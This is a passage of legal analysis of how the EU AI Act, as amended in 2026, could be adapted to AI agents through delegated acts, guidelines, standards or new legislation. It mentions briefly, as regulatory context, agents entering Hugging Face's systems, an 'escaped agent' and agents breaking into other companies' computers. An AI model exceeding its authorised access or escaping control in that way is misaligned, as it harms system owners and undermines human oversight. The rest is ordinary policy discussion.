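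An ordinary CV-sorting program might keep this exemption for a long time. The hiring agent would probably lose it when the firm replaced the underlying model, but it is less clear whether the agent would lose it if its memory changed and it started to favour local applicants. A recital in the 2024 Act treats a significant design change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, and the new preference is probably a substantial modification. But the firm could reply that a note saved in the agent's memory does not alter its design. An exempt agent may also never have had an initial assessment to compare the change with.

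### The only mention of agents

The amendment's recitals and articles do not mention agents. Negotiators agreed the text in May, two months before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems, but companies were already selling agents. The amendment does affect some agents indirectly, for instance by making the AI Office responsible for assistants that a laboratory builds on its own model.

Agents do appear in a new annex, Annex XIV, which lists codes for the kinds of AI an outside assessor is competent to examine. One code covers "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". The code creates no duties for providers and does not make any system high-risk. The firm that sells the hiring agent assesses its own product, so it will probably never need the code, but a company that builds an agent into a medical device might.

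The wording is awkward because another code already covers generative systems, including those based on general-purpose models. Most agents now on sale fit that description, so read literally, the code that names agents would cover few of them. The Commission can correct this by delegated act, since it may add, withdraw or move codes as technology changes. Technology-specific wording makes sense here because assessors need to know which technology they must understand, and the Commission can replace an outdated code without changing anyone's duties.

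### A specific ban inside a neutral law

The amendment also bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The Commission counts these as one new prohibition in its overview, but the Act lists them separately. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026. According to AI Law Wiki, Parliament's amendments included the ban on non-consensual images, so that ban took effect just over eight months after Parliament's vote.

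The ban is defined by a harm and doesn't depend on how the software works, so a new way of generating images would not make it obsolete. It also doesn't depend entirely on intended purpose. A provider may not sell a system meant to produce such images. Nor may it sell a general image generator if that result is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. A provider therefore can't avoid the ban just by not advertising that use. A user breaks the rule only by using the system for that purpose, so accidental output does not count.

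A similar rule could cover agents that break into other companies' computers. A regulator could ask whether break-ins were foreseeable and reproducible, and whether there were adequate safeguards, whatever the provider sold the system for. The rule would need an exception for security testing with the owner's permission. The new bans apply only when somebody sells an AI system, puts it into service or uses it, so the rule would also miss incidents before release unless the legislature changed the exclusion for testing.

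This approach suits results that are almost always wrong. It would work badly for payments or deleted files, because owners often want their agents to pay bills and delete files. For those, the legislature would need to impose a duty, such as requiring a person to approve large payments, and define what counts as large.

### What reopening the Act puts at risk

The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus as simplification, and Parliament used it to add a ban. Lawmakers can also use amendments to reduce protection. The 2024 Act required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Now they need only take measures to help staff develop that understanding, and they need not guarantee any particular level. This duty had applied since February 2025, so weakening it contradicts the conclusion of *Did the Digital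 Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. The change matters for agents because an employee who doesn't understand an agent is unlikely to notice when it goes wrong.

Machinery is a less clear case. The legislature moved it out of the part of the Act that applies the high-risk requirements directly. The Commission must instead use a delegated act to add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by August 2028. If the Commission does this well, people who work with machines may lose little protection, but that protection depends on rules it has yet to adopt.

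*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real", and on this view they have only given Brussels more time. Anyone who proposes new duties for agents will have to negotiate with people who agree with Raposo, and may have to accept weaker duties for hiring tools in return. The 2026 amendment shows that such a concession isn't inevitable, since the legislature kept every existing ban and added more, but it also shows that nobody can reopen the Act for one purpose only.

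Reopening the law also creates uncertainty. From November 2025 until summer 2026, companies could not be sure whether the high-risk duties would start in August 2026 or later. A company that prepared on time spent money earlier than it needed to and may be slower to prepare next time.

### How a delegated act works

Delegated acts avoid some of these problems because they change only what the legislature has allowed the Commission to change. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the legislature give the Commission power to supplement or amend only the "non-essential elements" of a law. That law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power.

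The treaty does not list the essential elements, but the Court of Justice has explained the idea. In 2012, in *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10), it annulled rules on border patrols at sea that the Council had adopted under an older form of delegation. The rules dealt with guards' powers to stop, board and search ships. The Court held that such powers involved political choices between conflicting interests and affected fundamental rights, so the legislature had to adopt the rules itself. By the same reasoning, the Commission could not require a licence for every AI agent by using a power to update a list.

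Article 97 of the AI Act sets out the procedure for delegated acts. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the delegated act and sends it to Parliament and the Council at the same time. They cannot change the text, but either can stop it from entering into force by objecting within three months. Either can also extend that deadline by another three months. An objection requires a majority of all members in Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council.

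Parliament or the Council can revoke any of the Commission's delegated powers at any time, although acts already in force remain valid. Most of these powers last five years from August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. A delegated act can take effect within a few months of adoption, without anyone reopening the rest of the law. But the Commission first needs time to gather evidence and write the act, so the full process may not be much quicker than the 2026 amendment.

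### What the Commission may change

The amended Act gives the Commission these powers:

| Article | What the Commission may do | Possible use for agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2(13) | Relax duties for AI in products whose own safety law protects people equally well | None for office agents |
| 6(6) and 6(7) | Add, modify or delete the conditions that exempt a listed use from the high-risk class | Delete an exception that no longer protects people |
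| 7(1) and 7(3) | Add, modify or remove uses in Annex III | Add a use within the eight areas |
| 11(3) | Update the required technical documentation | Ask for a record of an agent's tools and memory settings |
| 30(2) | Change the codes for outside assessors | Give agents a clearer code |
| 43(5) and 43(6) | Update assessment procedures and extend outside assessment | Require an outside body to assess hiring agents |
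| 47(5) | Update the provider's declaration of conformity | Very little |
| 51(3) | Change the computation threshold and add benchmarks | Add a test of long, unsupervised work |
| 52(4) | Update the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk | Describe autonomy and tool use in more detail |
| 53(5) and 53(6) | Set measurement methods and update model documentation | Require information that firms need to build safer agents |

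Most of these powers concern classification and paperwork. None of them lets the Commission write a new duty on human oversight or accuracy for hiring agents. The Commission could ask a provider to document its agent's memory, which would help a regulator, but could not use that power to limit what the agent remembers.

The power in Article 6 is also better suited to relaxing the rules than to tightening them. The Commission may add or modify exceptions when evidence shows that some listed systems pose no significant risk, but to tighten the rules it has to delete an exception. For example, its draft guidelines exempt software that schedules interviews. Suppose the Commission found that some agents were offering certain applicants only inconvenient times, so that those applicants dropped out. If it deleted the exception that covers scheduling software, a simple calendar program would lose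 the exemption too. The Commission could perhaps replace the exception with a narrower one in the same act, if it had evidence for both steps.

Article 51 is more promising. It requires the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold and supplement the benchmarks when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A threshold of 10^24 would cover the model in the earlier example, which used 9 × 10^24 operations, but also models that pose little danger. A benchmark for how long a model can work without help would measure something closer to the risk agents pose. It would not replace the threshold, though, because only computation creates the presumption that a model poses systemic risk. Laboratories might also train models to do well or badly on a known test.

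### Could the Commission add agents that make payments?

Suppose the Commission wanted to add "agents with access to payment systems" to Annex III. The aim would be to cover the accounting agent, which checks invoices and starts payments but is subject to few duties under the Act. The new entry would have to meet both conditions in Article 7(1).

One condition is that the systems must threaten health and safety or fundamental rights at least as seriously as the uses already on the list. The Commission has to weigh eleven criteria. Several support the proposal, including how autonomously a system acts, how easily a person can override it and how easily the result can be reversed. An agent may transfer money without asking, for example, and the money can be hard to recover.

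Other criteria count against it. The Commission must consider whether EU law already offers effective remedies, and payment law entitles customers to a refund of many unauthorised payments. It is unclear whether that helps a customer who gave the agent access to her account. The Commission must also show more than a financial loss. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property, so the Commission could reasonably argue that an agent that loses a pensioner's savings does enough harm. It would have a weaker case that making an office pay for twenty pallets of paper is as serious as discrimination in hiring.

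The other condition is that providers intend the systems for use in one of the eight areas of Annex III, and the proposed entry does not meet it. The nearest area is "access to and enjoyment of essential private services", and a bank account may well be an essential service. But the accounting agent uses an account its owner already has and does not decide who may have one. The Commission could argue that a botched payment interferes with the owner's "enjoyment" of the account, but then almost any agent that bought something would fall within the area. A court would probably say that the legislature chose eight areas to set a limit.

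The wording would also need work, because Annex III lists uses, and access to a payment system is a technical feature. The Commission would have more success with narrower entries:

| Proposed use | Within the eight areas? | Comparable risk? | Could the Commission add it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a person may open or keep a bank account | Yes, if banking is an essential private service | Probably | Probably |
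| Running a payment network that banks depend on | Perhaps, as critical infrastructure | Probably | Perhaps |
| Managing a pensioner's savings | Probably not | Arguably | Probably not |
| Paying a company's invoices | No | Doubtful | No |

The two uses the Commission has the best chance of adding have little to do with the accounting agent. Article 7 works well when a new product does something similar to the listed uses, but agents are often new in that they can do damage in any area.

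It is also unclear when the Commission may start using this power. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, the provision applies to Annex III only from 2 December 2027. Article 7 belongs to the part of the Act that the 2026 amendment postponed, which supports that reading. But Article 97 counts the five years from August 2024, which would be odd if the Commission could not act for the first three. If the 2027 date is right, the legislature delayed the power to update the high-risk list along with the high-risk duties. The start date is clear for the power over the computation threshold, because that power belongs to the chapter on general-purpose models, which has applied since August 2025.

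### What only the legislature can change

To cover the accounting agent, Parliament and the Council would have to add a ninth area, perhaps for systems that control other people's money or data. They would also have to make any changes to the definitions in Article 3, including those of "intended purpose" and "substantial modification".

The Commission has no delegated power over the exclusion for testing either, so if a court rejects the Commission's reading of that exclusion, only the legislature can close the gap. Likewise, only the legislature can change Article 25's requirement for written agreements with suppliers who may not know that an agent is using their tools. It would also have to amend the law to add a ban, a transparency duty, or a class of systemic-risk agents with separate duties for their providers.

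These are mostly political choices, so the Commission should not be able to make them alone, and it cannot. Adding a ninth area could bring thousands of small software firms under the Act's heaviest duties, and changing the exclusion for testing would affect how every laboratory does research. The EU faced a similar choice in telecoms, where the legislature itself created the new category for email and messaging in 2018.

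The legislature could still leave the details to the Commission. It did this for machinery, telling the Commission which requirements to carry over, what level of protection to maintain and when the rules must apply. For agents, it could create the ninth area and let the Commission list the uses within it, or require approval for irreversible actions and let the Commission adjust the amounts. Companies would have less certainty about future rules, but the Commission could correct a badly chosen amount without reopening the Act.

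### When the Commission must review the Act

Article 112 requires the Commission to check regularly whether the law needs changing. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy gives these main dates:

| Deadline | What the Commission must assess |
|---|---|
| Every year | Whether to change the high-risk uses in Annex III or the prohibitions |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Whether to extend or add areas in Annex III, change the transparency list or improve supervision |
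| 2 August 2028 | Whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources |
| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The Act as a whole, including the structure of enforcement |
| 2 August 2031 | How enforcement has worked in the first years |

The yearly check began when the Act entered into force in August 2024, so on an ordinary reading two checks have fallen due. The check is the natural place to consider whether agents have created new high-risk uses. But it does not cover high-risk areas, so the Commission need not consider adding a ninth area until the 2028 review. By then, the high-risk duties for recruitment will have applied for only eight months, which leaves little time to learn how well they work for agents.

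Suppose the Commission recommended a ninth area on 2 August 2028 and proposed an amendment the same day. The change would enter into force in April 2029 if the legislature moved as fast as it did on the Digital Omnibus, or in late 2031 if it took as long as it did on the original Act. Companies would probably get extra time to prepare in either case.

The Commission can propose amendments without waiting for these reviews. Article 112 requires it to do so whenever amendments are necessary, taking developments in technology into account. It proposed the Digital Omnibus more than two and a half years before the first four-yearly report was due.

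## What can guidance, codes and standards change?

The Commission can publish guidelines on what the present text of the Act means without waiting for a review of the Act. It can also ask other bodies to write technical standards and codes of practice. All three can set out how the firm that sells the hiring agent can carry out the duties it already has, but none can give the accounting agent's provider a duty that the Act does not contain. They also differ in legal force.

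### How much weight do guidelines carry?

Guidelines do not bind courts, but national judges cannot ignore them. The leading case is *Grimaldi* (C-322/88), from 1989. Salvatore Grimaldi had a hand condition that he blamed on working with a pneumatic drill. As Stefan recounts, the Belgian fund for occupational diseases refused to compensate him because the condition was not on Belgium's list. The Commission had recommended that member states adopt a European list that included it. The Court of Justice held that a recommendation could not give Grimaldi any rights, but that national courts must take recommendations into consideration, especially where they help to interpret national law or supplement binding EU rules.

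The Court did not say how much consideration is enough. Benjamin, Liguori and colleagues find in *Taking Soft Law Into Account… of Course!* that the doctrine's role in national law is still ambiguous more than 30 years later. A judge can probably satisfy the doctrine by reading the guidelines and explaining why she disagrees. The Court of Justice can reject the Commission's interpretation outright, much as American judges have been able to reject an agency's since *Loper Bright*.

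But most disputes never reach a judge. Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the high-risk guidelines, so a software firm that disagrees with them has to be willing to go to court. Guidelines also restrict the Commission. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, a 2005 competition case, the Court held that the Commission risks breaching principles such as equal treatment if it departs from its own published rules. An AI laboratory that relies on guidance from the AI Office therefore has some protection.

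Guidelines are hard to challenge directly. In 2014 the Commission issued a recommendation on online gambling, although the EU institutions had agreed that it was not the time to propose legislation, according to *EU Recommendations and Judicial Review*. Belgium asked the EU courts to annul the recommendation, calling it "a hidden directive". The courts refused to hear the case because the recommendation was not binding.

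EU soft law can be challenged indirectly, when a national court asks the Court of Justice whether it is valid. Gentile (2021) discusses two cases in which the Court reviewed soft law this way for the first time. In one, a French banking federation had challenged its regulator's announcement that it would apply European guidelines, and the Court upheld the guidelines. In the other, *BT v Balgarska Narodna Banka* (C-501/18), which Hubkova (2021) covers in a case note, the Court found part of a recommendation invalid because it was based on a misreading of EU law on bank deposits.

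### Does following the code count as compliance?

Harmonised standards have more force than guidelines. If the hiring agent meets one, the law presumes it satisfies the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. The firm may ignore the standard, but then it has to prove compliance another way. The Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards are part of EU law, although private bodies write them.

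If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself. Gardhouse and colleagues describe these as binding, but under Article 41 a provider may use another solution if it can justify that solution as at least equivalent.

Sources disagree about whether following the Code of Practice for general-purpose models gives a presumption of conformity. Gardhouse and colleagues write that it does, while the European Parliament's research service says that only harmonised standards do.

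The research service is right. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the Act let a provider "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, but they mention a presumption of conformity only for standards. A laboratory that has signed the Code can offer its adherence as evidence, but the AI Office can still conclude that it broke the Act. A laboratory that has not signed, such as Meta, must show by other adequate means that it complies.

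As of October 2026, no laboratory can get the presumption, because the Commission has not even requested standards for general-purpose models. The Commission presents the Code as a comparable tool, but the difference between the Code and standards could matter in a dispute over an escaped agent, because OpenAI could not settle it just by proving that it had followed the Code.

### The record on speed

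People usually defend guidance and standards as quicker than legislation. So far they have mostly been late.

| Instrument | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for high-risk systems | April 2025, then August 2025 | One appeared in October 2026 |
| Code for general-purpose models | May 2025 | Published in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties started |
| High-risk guidelines | 2 February 2026 | Draft on 19 May 2026, apparently no final version by early December |
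| Transparency guidelines | None in the Act | Published on 20 July 2026, 13 days before the duties started |

The last date comes from Piñeiro (2026), in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*. According to DLA Piper, the Commission delayed the high-risk draft to take account of comments from earlier consultations. It had started consulting in June 2025, so by December 2026 it had spent nearly 18 months on guidelines that do not bind courts. The Digital Omnibus went from proposal to entry into force in 250 days. The legislature had the easier task, because the Omnibus did not address most of the Act's hard questions, while the guidelines have to classify hundreds of possible products. Even so, it is hard to argue that guidance is always faster than legislation.

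The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for the high-risk standards in May 2023. The one that has appeared, on quality management, covers how the hiring firm should organise its procedures, but not how to test a ranking for bias or what a stop button should stop. According to Nannini and colleagues, public consultation on that standard finished in January 2026, and six other main drafts had not reached that stage in early 2026. The standards bodies agreed to publish six of the most delayed drafts straight after a favourable consultation vote, and aimed to finish by the end of the year.

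These delays have also affected binding rules and the Commission's use of its binding powers. Missing standards were one reason the legislature postponed the high-risk duties. On 22 May 2026 the Commission reported on its yearly check of the banned practices and high-risk uses. Addleshaw Goddard says the Commission thought it premature to change either list, partly because the high-risk guidelines were still unfinished. Those guidelines are non-binding and were already more than three months late. The Commission did name systems intended to develop or distribute malware among the issues to watch.

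### What the Commission plans for agents

The European Commission still describes its thinking on agents as preliminary, and says the AI Office will consider strategies for dealing with their risks "if need be". It has also invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including a contract to evaluate the safety and security of agents.

On 16 November 2026 the AI Office presented the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies, universities and civil society, with possible subjects for advice. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, members split into groups to discuss either AI companions or AI agents. None of this commits the Commission to publishing guidelines on agents.

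In April 2026 Nannini and colleagues found no AI Office guidance specifically about agents. Since then the Commission has addressed agents in parts of the transparency guidelines and the draft high-risk guidelines. It plans further guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on responsibilities along the supply chain. The firm that sells the hiring agent will have to piece its answer together from several documents.

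Gardhouse and Oueslati sensibly propose dividing the work between standards and AI Office guidance. Standards would explain how people can oversee an autonomous agent, how a provider should manage data that an agent collects continuously, and how to measure accuracy when a task has no correct answer. The guidance would be for laboratories whose models pose systemic risk, because their duties already apply. It would explain how far a laboratory must foresee other companies building agents on its model, which safeguards against loss of control are good enough, and who must deal with harm that arises only when agents interact.

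The draft standards partly address agents. Nannini and colleagues report that the risk management draft requires providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is, and that the cybersecurity draft lists open-ended code execution as a risk. But much of the research on attacks against agents was published too late for the drafters of the cybersecurity standard to use. An outdated standard could do harm, because a provider that follows it keeps the presumption of conformity until the standard is changed or the Commission withdraws it.

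Even a current standard may leave the hardest decision to the provider. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the standard on accuracy offers metrics and methods but no pass mark. The hiring firm would learn how to count misread qualifications but would still have to decide how many are acceptable.

### What guidance does well

Companies need help applying the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which experts examined 106 uses of AI and could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them. The experts did this before the Act's text was final, but many of the classification boundaries are still unclear.

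The transparency guidelines are probably the best example of what guidance can add. The Act requires that people know when they are dealing with AI. The guidelines explain what this means for an agent that emails a plumber, negotiates with another agent or rewrites a news page every hour. Putting such examples in a statute would take years, and the statute would still not cover the next product.

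Guidance is also easier to revise. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, the Commission considers the examples in its high-risk draft open to continuous updating. Suppose a scheduling agent offers some applicants only inconvenient interview times. To cover such agents by delegated act, the Commission might have to delete an exception that simple calendar programs also need. In guidelines, it could instead explain that steering applicants this way is not a "narrow procedural task". That would be a fair reading of the existing words, and calendar programs would keep their exemption.

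But a company that designs its product around an example has no guarantee that the example will stay in the guidance. A company can also ignore guidance it finds expensive. The 2026 amendment made this more likely for monitoring after release. The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for providers' monitoring plans, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the Commission now only has to issue guidance that includes a template. Providers of hiring agents must still have a plan, but they will have more freedom to write one that leaves out what the agent has stored in its memory.

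### Who writes the rules?

Most members of the committee that drafts the AI standards come from industry. Academics and civil society groups may join, but Gardhouse and colleagues say that few do, often because they lack the money or do not know they can. More than a thousand people and organisations took part in drafting the general-purpose code, under independent chairs. But near the end of the process, critics complained that several American laboratories had privileged access to it.

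The Advisory Forum has a similar problem. Dantas, who represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the Forum, describes its first meeting in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*. Many of the roughly 180 members come from universities and civil society. The Forum does not fund their work, while companies send paid staff supported by a team and a budget.

Industry has to take part, since few outsiders know how a commercial agent manages its memory, and it does not always get its way, as the high-risk draft shows. The more serious objection is that guidance can settle questions that elected politicians should decide. The gambling recommendation is the best example, because the Commission acted where the institutions had chosen not to legislate, and Belgium could not get a court to consider its complaint.

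Guidance can also remove protection without a vote. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* reports that CDT Europe, a digital rights group, opposes suggestions to leave systems based on linear and logistic regression outside the high-risk list. Lenders can use these long-established statistical methods to score borrowers. A provider has the money and the motive to go to court if guidelines treat its system too strictly, but a rejected borrower harmed by a wrongly excluded system may never find out that it existed.

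The Commission also has an interest in how the eight areas of Annex III are defined, because it may add high-risk uses only within them, and its draft guidelines help define them. DLA Piper notes that the draft counts bank accounts and payment services as essential private services, but not buying stocks. That reading is reasonable. It also strengthens the Commission's case for adding agents that decide who may open an account, and weakens any case for adding agents that invest a pensioner's savings.

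### Does paragraph 12 interpret the Act or extend it?

Paragraph 12 of the high-risk draft treats a broadly marketed assistant as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out the high-risk uses. BSA, a software industry association, says in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) that this and two related paragraphs "effectively eliminate the GPAI [general-purpose AI] system category" and conflict with the Act's definition of intended purpose. It wants responsibility to fall on the customer who chooses to use a general tool for a high-risk task.

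Dantas replies that this misstates the paragraph, which does not make a system high-risk merely because it can rank applicants. A provider can stay out of the high-risk category by actually limiting those uses. He adds that laboratories already train models to refuse dangerous requests, so they cannot claim to be unable to restrict their models. Recognising every job application may be harder for an office assistant than refusing a request for bomb-making instructions, but under paragraph 12 a provider mainly needs clear and consistent documents. Dantas is right that the category would survive.

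Whether the Commission has stayed within the Act depends on what the provider has said about its system. If a firm's advertisements show a manager ranking applicants while its terms of service forbid that use, paragraph 12 is an ordinary interpretation of the Act, because Article 3(12) expressly includes sales material. The same is true if the firm offers an assistant for every office task, since hiring is one.

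The position is different if the firm says its assistant can read, write and calculate for any department but never mentions decisions about people. Under Article 3(12), the use must be one the provider has specified. Under paragraph 12, a broad description and a missing exclusion would be enough to infer one, and the purpose "will be deemed" to include high-risk uses. Legislatures use that phrase to make the law treat something as true whether or not it is.

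Article 25 also counts against the Commission. It requires the original provider to help a customer who turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, unless the provider had clearly ruled out that change. The legislature therefore seems to have expected some general-purpose systems to start outside the high-risk class even when their providers had not ruled out such a change. But on a broad reading of paragraph 12, many of those systems would have been high-risk from the start.

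The Commission can answer that a provider should not escape the Act's heaviest duties by being vague. The Court of Justice might agree, because it often reads protective laws in light of their purpose, as it did when it held that Google was a data controller. On the text alone, though, paragraph 12 mostly interprets the Act but extends it where it treats a provider's silence as an intention. The Commission could reduce the problem in the final version by requiring a positive sign that the provider offers the assistant for a listed use, or for all uses. It could also give examples of exclusions that are clear enough, as BSA asks.

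If the Commission keeps the present wording of the guidelines, companies may wait years for an answer from the courts. National authorities cannot enforce the high-risk duties for hiring agents until December 2027, and in the Gmail case the Court of Justice took more than a year to answer the German court's questions. An industry association could go to court sooner, as the French bankers did, by challenging a national authority that announces it will follow the guidelines. Parliament and the Council could also settle the matter by adding a sentence on general-purpose systems to Article 3(12). Unlike the Commission, they would not have to show that the existing text supports their position.
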